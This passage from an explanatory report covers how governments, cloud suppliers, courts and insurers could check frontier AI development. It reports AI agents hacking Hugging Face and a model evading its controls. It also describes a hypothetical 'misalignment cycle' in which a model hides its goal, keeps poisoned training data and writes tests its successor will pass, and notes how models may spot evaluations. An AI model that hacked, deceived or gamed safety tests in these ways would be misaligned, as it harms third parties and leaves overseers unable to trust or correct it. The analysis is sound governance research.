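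Monitoring network traffic might help, because answers to customers have to leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have to trust or examine every chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets inspectors check the entries. It then has to show that the unverified chip-hours aren't enough for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors verified 95 per cent of them, about 44 million would remain, a fifth of what the 90-day run needs.

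But better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model until the remaining fifth was enough, and a developer could split the work between several sites. Inspectors could test the register by rerunning some of the work, but both sides would have to trust the computers used for the test. The paper concludes that verification looks difficult. Auditors enforcing minimum shares of compute would face some of the same problems.

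*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the checks into the hardware. A separate processor would issue receipts for each chip's work, then combine them into a statement of what the whole cluster had done, without revealing the customer's code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds simpler methods, including power measurements, security cameras, satellite images and inspections for hidden rooms. These methods would be easier to introduce because the tools already exist, but they are better at finding a secret data centre than at showing what a known one is doing.

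A chip's location is easier to establish. One method is to send the chip a coded message from a server in a known place and time the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The Chip Security Act would require this or a similar method for advanced chips outside the United States. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". However, in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it.

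The bill may pass soon as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee now supported a group of measures on chip sales to China. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would give officials up to a year to impose the requirement. That version would also accept periodic inspections instead of electronic checks, and an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips back beforehand. Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal what a chip was doing, and the bill doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most frontier training takes place.

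### A cloud company considers suspending Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market filing describes its contracts with several cloud companies. Of these companies, SpaceX can most easily end its contract. Suppose that in January 2027 SpaceX's executives hear that a model Anthropic is training on their machines has tried to evade its controls, and they consider cutting Anthropic off.

SpaceX could see how many machines Anthropic was using, for how long, and how much power they drew. It could probably tell that a large training run was under way. It couldn't see how the model behaved, so it would have to learn that from Anthropic, a whistleblower or a journalist.

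*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that neither side can cancel the agreements during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May. A training run can take about three months, so Anthropic might finish one before the notice expired. Elon Musk has claimed a faster route, writing that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. But Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement of the deal didn't mention this right, and it is unclear whether the contract includes it.

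SpaceX would give up about $3.1 billion a month once it had delivered all the capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5 per cent, of its revenue, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic.

The loss would be smaller because SpaceX has another use for the machines. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing from May showing that the company was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. In The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk says that SpaceX itself asked for the short lease and might need the compute back if it became scarce. SpaceX therefore has the most reason to cut off Anthropic when it wants the chips for a competing model. This would slow Anthropic down, but the machines would still contribute to the takeoff.

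Anthropic could move some of its work quickly because it has built software to spread work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Finding spare machines would be harder. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about half of its $9.9 billion compute budget on short-term capacity, which it hopes to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. It expects to pay for much of its future capacity only after September 2027, well after SpaceX could leave.

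Short-term compute costs much more than the rest, so losing it would take away less than half of Anthropic's capacity. Suppose the company lost 40 per cent. Figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) imply that serving customers took about a fifth of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers entirely, its research would have a quarter less compute than before. That would hurt, but the company could probably finish its most important training run by giving it the remaining machines.

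Amazon might be able to act sooner. Its standard cloud terms let it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's activity threatens anyone's security, and a model breaking into another company's computers would surely qualify. But large customers usually negotiate their own terms. Anthropic can end its contract if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. An unjustified suspension might count as such a breach. Amazon could then lose much of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend by April 2036.

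### When suppliers have cut customers off

Amazon has shown that a cloud company can act fast. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, it told the social network Parler that it would suspend service the next day because Parler wasn't removing violent posts. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, and the site stayed offline for about a month. Parler was a small customer whose posts anyone could read, so Amazon had plenty of evidence and little to lose. It would have less evidence about a frontier company's unreleased model, and more to lose by suspending that company.

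Microsoft's suspension of services to an Israeli military unit is a closer comparison. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. In September, after finding evidence for parts of the report, it disabled some of the unit's services. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data. Microsoft was willing and able to act, but it learned what was happening too late, and only because journalists had found out.

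A cut-off works much better when every supplier has to take part. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken export rules. ZTE could not quickly replace American chips and software, and less than four weeks later it announced that its main operations had stopped. The ban ended in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its leaders. A frontier company that lost all its chip and cloud suppliers would be in similar trouble, though it could keep using any machines it owned.

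### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

The cloud companies are unlikely to organise such a boycott themselves, because they have invested in AI developers. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation.

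Investors can attach conditions to this money, which could let them restrain a company without switching anything off. But the conditions Zinner describes encourage growth. Google can defer some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon provides further financing in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity.

The cloud contracts make slowing down more expensive too. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money even if it leaves the machines idle. It could use them to serve customers during a pause in training, but most customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

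These suppliers also compete with Anthropic, which warns in its filing that they could put their own need for compute first. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, it would therefore look suspicious even if its safety concerns were sincere, and an agreement between Google, Amazon and Microsoft to cut off a competitor could break antitrust law. The three have kept supplying Anthropic throughout its dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests they don't abandon a valuable customer easily.

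Some frontier developers have no independent cloud supplier to refuse them. Google DeepMind uses Google's data centres, and Meta and SpaceX have built their own. Heim and colleagues recognised this problem and wanted oversight to cover companies that supply their own compute. Anthropic is also trying to reduce its dependence on the big cloud providers. Forlini reports that under a plan called Anthropic Direct, the company will lease chips in dedicated data centres managed by outside partners and pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The partners could still refuse to cooperate, but they don't develop frontier models and may know even less than the big cloud providers about what Anthropic is doing.

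Chip makers lose most of their influence once they have delivered the chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch and shouldn't have one, because hackers could use it too. Nvidia could refuse to supply replacements and software updates, but this would take a long time to matter. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips for 54 days in 2024, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted training about 220 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year at that rate. A company could easily complete several training runs before the shortage became serious.

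### Export controls and smuggling

Chip suppliers have refused customers on a large scale mainly because governments told them to. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules cover foreign factories that use American technology, so they bind TSMC as well as Nvidia. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

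Smugglers have found ways around the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The admission is credible because it was against Nvidia's interest. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

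Senators also asked about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Nvidia hadn't found proof, and the Justice Department was also investigating. If the world's largest AI chip company can't establish where one customer's chips have gone, it will have difficulty determining how customers use them.

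Chinese developers don't need to smuggle chips if they can rent them abroad. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statement of the chairman, Tim Scott, who cited reports of developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce its existing policies without something like banks' identity checks.

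The Commerce Department had moved in that direction a few weeks before the hearing. On 15 November its export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using these chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Exports of the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for some American companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, four days after it was announced, whereas SpaceX would need 90 days to end a contract with Anthropic.

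Despite the leaks, the controls seem to have had a large effect on China's supply of compute. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

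Huawei will probably lag behind Nvidia for some time. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is a major bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates in its longer report that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

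A change in US policy could narrow the gap much faster than smuggling could. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

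After four years of export controls, the shortage has left China with far less compute than the United States, but its AI models are still less than a year behind.

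## The case that courts and insurers set limits

A chief executive can approve a dangerous training run without telling a regulator, a supplier or the board. But if the model causes serious harm, its victims can sue, and the company may have to pay them. Supporters of liability argue that the threat of a lawsuit influences decisions that outsiders never see. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), liability gives a company a financial reason to find risks while it can still fix them.

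A regulator has to define a dangerous model in advance, whereas liability leaves that judgement to the people who know the model best and makes their company pay if they get it wrong. Liability also covers internal deployment. If a company's research agents break into a hospital's computers, the hospital can claim damages whether or not the model was ever on sale. An insurer that might have to pay such claims would charge a careless company more than a careful one, even before any accident.

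The Trump administration likes this approach. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, because few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how it shares responsibility with its customers. Criminal law has gaps too. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) notes that the Justice Department has long prosecuted hackers, but that the main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acts against its developer's wishes.

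### From days to years

The fastest legal route is an emergency injunction. A US federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order the day someone asks for it. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can last until trial but usually takes weeks or months to get. The applicant must show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that an order would be fair and in the public interest. They normally also have to put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. If the order would delay a frontier training run, the judge could set the security at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few nonprofits have.

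A court has delayed a new technology before. In May 1984, eight months after opponents sued, Judge John Sirica blocked a University of California field test of genetically engineered bacteria because the National Institutes of Health had approved it without properly studying its environmental effects. The test didn't take place until 1987. But no federal agency approves AI training runs, so opponents of a run have no approval to challenge.

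State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws without having been harmed themselves, but their cases tend to take months. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and accused it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The judge still hadn't ruled in mid-November, and OpenAI could have started and finished a three-month training run in the time since Florida first sued.

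Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government ask a court to block a model. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*, reports that the company has also recommended court orders to California's governor. Judges would then have a law written specifically for blocking models, though their orders could block only releases.

### Suing before the harm

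Someone who sues in federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. Fear of a catastrophe isn't enough. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that they lacked standing because their fear was speculative. The same court hears appeals from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

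A past injury isn't always enough to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked asked for an injunction against chokeholds. The Supreme Court refused because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. A company hacked by an AI agent could sue for the damage, but it might face the same obstacle if it asked a federal judge to stop the developer's next model.

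The most ambitious case so far relies on state law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance (Novak Jones, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development*). They also quote warnings from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, which will make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger.

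California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may have standing. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt research at five huge companies while the federal government insists that America must stay ahead of China, so an early injunction seems unlikely. If they got one, it would bind all five at once.

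### What lawsuits have changed so far

| Case | Filed | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | February 2024, then again in August 2024 | A jury rejected the claims in May 2026 |
| Authors v. Anthropic | August 2024 | A judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 |
| A bereaved mother v. Character.AI and Google | October 2024 | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
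| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | The request for an injunction was pending in mid-November |
| A public interest law group v. OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI says the case has no merit |

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, asked a court to undo its conversion into a business, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. In March 2025 a judge refused to block the reorganisation while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October. The new structure was seven months old when a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general of Delaware and California got more out of OpenAI because they could object before the change took effect. Musk's suit did uncover useful information, including Ilya Sutskever's sworn testimony about a 52-page memo he had sent OpenAI's independent directors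 before they dismissed Sam Altman, but this became public two years after the dismissal.

The copyright case against Anthropic is better evidence that liability can be expensive for an AI company. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. In summer 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work in the worst cases, which would have come to $72 billion for about 482,000 books. Within six weeks of Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a group, Anthropic agreed to settle, and it paid about $3,000 a book. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest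 known settlement of a US copyright case.

The threat of ruin therefore worked quickly once it was credible. But Anthropic had begun downloading the books in 2021, five years before the final approval, and the lawsuit alone took 23 months. The settlement left Anthropic's models on the market and amounted to less than 1 per cent of the $183 billion at which investors had valued the company in September 2025. The plaintiffs could also count the stolen books, and a statute set damages for each, advantages that victims of a rogue model may lack.

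Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide seem to have changed products sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, two months before it agreed to settle. Both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that several developers face claims that their products caused mental illness or wrongful death. These cases give companies reasons to make released products safer, but they have little effect on how fast companies train the next model.

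The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, should have been a good test of liability for internal deployment. OpenAI had both built and used the agents, so it had no customer to blame. But TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was not suing. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute and a full record of what the agents had done. Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. A company in Hugging Face's position may reasonably prefer a deal to a long lawsuit against one of the largest companies in its industry.

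A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI instead. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) and wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Since the agents hacked someone else, the group will probably have to explain why it is entitled to sue.

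### How an insurer could restrain a company

An insurer can require precautions as a condition of cover, send auditors to check them, raise the price, or refuse to insure a company. It might, for instance, refuse to pay for damage caused by any model that had done AI research without human review. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) traces this influence back to 1752, when Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurer in Philadelphia. The insurer encouraged people to build in brick and helped spread methods of fire prevention.

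Insurers can sometimes stop an activity by refusing to cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how ships stopped sailing through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 when insurers withdrew their cover. But shipowners need insurance because lenders and ports demand it, whereas a frontier company can legally train a model without any. A customer refused by one insurer may also find another. In 1781, Benjamin Franklin's insurance company stopped covering houses with trees in front of them, and three years later a competitor opened to insure those houses.

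Insurers would also need reliable information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, including their internal deployments, and insurers could use the results. It warns that some findings may be out of date within days or weeks, while insurance policies usually last a year. Only the highest level of audit it proposes could rule out serious deception by the company, and that level isn't yet feasible.

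### What insurers cover now

Insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. That month Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, described specialist insurers and start-ups moving in to offer the missing coverage.

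Insurers tend to cover particular kinds of loss. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They found that some policies cover AI explicitly, some exclude it, and some older ones never mention it, which leaves customers unsure whether they are covered. They consider dependence on a few frontier models the really new problem for insurers.

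Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. But if all the businesses use the same model and one fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $10 billion at once. The average cost is the same, but a single bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

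Frontier companies can buy very little insurance compared with the harm they might do. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for future claims. If they did that instead of buying insurance, no insurer would check their precautions.

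### When the loss is larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is planning a training run with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The other $95 billion of expected harm falls on everyone else.

If a delay would cost the company $20 billion and halve the risk, it would save society $50 billion on average but save the company only $2.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would not delay. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money the defendant doesn't have. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more dangerous, since the potential harm grows while the most a company can pay stays the same.

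Many experts think the danger is greater than 1 per cent. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5 per cent. It also reports that Amodei puts the risk between 10 and 25 per cent. A chief executive who accepts that chance of dying with everyone else probably won't change course to avoid bankruptcy. The company's investors and lenders might think differently, but they will press for caution only if they expect a catastrophe after which courts and markets still work.

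### Compulsory insurance and a mutual

One reply is to make insurance compulsory. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to car insurance, which nearly every US state requires. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates car safety, and they need its ratings to be accurate.

Suppose the law made the company in the example buy $50 billion of cover. Together the company and its insurer could pay $550 billion, which is still only 5.5 per cent of the harm instead of 5 per cent. The main benefit would come from the premium, which would depend on the insurer's expected loss. That loss would be $500 million if the risk was 1 per cent, and half as much if the company halved the risk. The company would therefore get a discount for being careful now, even though its leaders may not expect a disaster. The law would have to stop companies from meeting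 the requirement with insurers they own, which would have little reason to challenge them.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that frontier companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They want it to enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. They think courts are too slow and lack the expertise for the job, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, not in investigations by experts. All three work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the market, but their criticism of courts fits the copyright case well.

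A mutual could make companies care about each other's mistakes, especially if the law also made them share liability for damage that one company couldn't cover. Suppose five companies are each worth $500 billion and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. If each had to help pay for the others' disasters, its expected loss would rise from $5 billion to nearly $25 billion, with about $20 billion of that coming from its competitors' behaviour. It would have no more reason than before to be careful itself, but it would have a strong reason to check on the other four. This would be valuable because executives often say reckless rivals prevent them from slowing down. However, the companies would need to show competitors some of their most sensitive research, and they might use the mutual to go easy on each other or keep newcomers out.

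### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry already shares risk in this way. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear power plants to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each of their reactors, which provides roughly $16 billion across about 95 reactors. The blogger aashishreddy explains that sharing the cost gave every operator a stake in the others' safety, and was one reason they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

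Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit plants and grade them, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades to set premiums. INPO can be tough on the companies it inspects. After regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 for having operators asleep on duty, INPO sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

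Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers alone would be liable, even if nobody could prove they had been careless, and the law would cap the amount they owed. They would also have to carry insurance. The rules would cover both catastrophes and near misses that could easily have become catastrophes.

The comparison has limits. Nuclear operators need a licence, and the regulator shut Peach Bottom, not INPO or an insurer. Operators also sell electricity in different regions and rarely compete to build a better reactor first, so they lose little by sharing what they learn. And $16 billion is small even for a nuclear accident, since Japan's government expects the Fukushima disaster to cost well over $100 billion.

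### Punitive damages and a state backstop

Courts can't punish companies for some risks after a catastrophe, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that they do so after smaller accidents. When an accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute, Weil agrees that existing law doesn't do enough to deter very large harms, but argues that liability is a suitable remedy because people can often trace AI harms to particular systems and companies.

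In the earlier example, the company avoids paying for $95 billion of the expected harm. If the same carelessness also caused ten small accidents on average, courts could recover that amount by adding $9.5 billion to the damages for each. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual loss. If Hugging Face had lost $100 million, a court could probably add no more than about $900 million. Weil calls for three changes to the law in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). Large penalties for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them, especially those inside the company that nobody else had noticed.

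Several proposals would have the government help cover the largest losses. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes government backstops among the tools that catastrophic AI risks may need, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop in stages. Another article, in AI Frontiers, uses the federal terrorism insurance programme of 2002 as a model.

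A government backstop would help victims, but it could make companies less careful if taxpayers paid for their mistakes. To prevent that, officials would have to charge companies according to their risk, so they would need the same inside information as a private insurer. Even then, covering $10 trillion would take about two years of federal revenue.

Manufacturers and utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors without protection from ruinous claims, so Congress was able to require insurance in return for that protection before the first full-scale commercial plant opened. Frontier AI companies are already training their most powerful models with almost no insurance, so Congress has much less to offer them.

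## How much internal deployment hides

Boards, governments, suppliers, courts and insurers can act only on what they know, and outsiders usually can't examine a model closely until its developer releases it. By then the company may have been using it for months. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and that it released Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year after completing it.

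Before a model is released, it can help build its successor by writing code for the next training run, filtering the data and helping test the result. The successor may be well under way before customers have tried the first model. A regulator that waits for a release misses the model's first internal use, the decision to let it do research, and perhaps the start of the next training run.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticised safety policies that concentrate on testing before a public launch. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users, but an AI model can harm people who never use it. Thieves could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals of its own while working on the company's systems. METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw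 a model from sale, but the weights remain at risk of theft for as long as the company keeps them.

Models may also have fewer restrictions inside the company than outside it. Customers get versions that refuse harmful requests, while researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions that don't. A model that does AI research also needs things no customer's model would have, such as a share of the computing cluster and the code for training its successor.

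### Two definitions

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition covers the models that outsiders can't examine, but a model no longer qualifies once it goes on sale, even if thousands of copies still do the company's research. A company could also avoid a rule based on this definition by selling access to a few customers.

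In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, even if outsiders can use it too. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core infrastructure.

Their definition has a different gap, because it would probably leave out a secret model that planned a company's lobbying or traded on financial markets, even though such a model could make the company much more powerful. A rule that covered all real work done with AI inside a company would also apply to an employee who used a public chatbot to tidy up an email.

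### Misaligned research and hidden power

A company could unknowingly give research work to a misaligned model. Suppose a model has learned a goal its developers didn't intend, and hides it. The company asks it to filter the training data for its successor and to write some of the safety tests. The model could keep data that teaches the successor the same goal, then write tests that the successor will pass. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "misalignment cycle", because each generation could pass its faults on to a more capable one.

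The cycle is still a hypothesis. It requires a model to keep up a deception over many tasks while people and other models check some of its work. But the checks aren't very reliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a more specific test, in which Britain's AI Security Institute simulates research work inside an AI company. Even a good simulation may give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test.

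The other danger, which doesn't require misalignment, is that a company's leaders could have a model far better than anything available to the public and use it for their own benefit. Stix and colleagues worry that such a company could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone noticed. IFP suggests that such a company might dominate parts of the economy or gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, but describes these risks as speculative.

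Hidden internal deployment is more serious the further internal models are ahead of public ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead of the public can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. That lead is useful, but rivals are usually close enough to catch up. If the doubling time fell to one month, a six-month lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. A delay in release that does little harm now could therefore become dangerous later in a takeoff.

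### How much of the research AI does

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share was over 80 per cent by May 2026 and over 90 per cent by November. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

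Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Such estimates may be unreliable. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

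Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the figure for another reason. Making employees four times as productive wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments still need compute and time, but it should speed progress up a good deal. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its rate of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The post's guess is that a fivefold gain would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to double speed as early as March.

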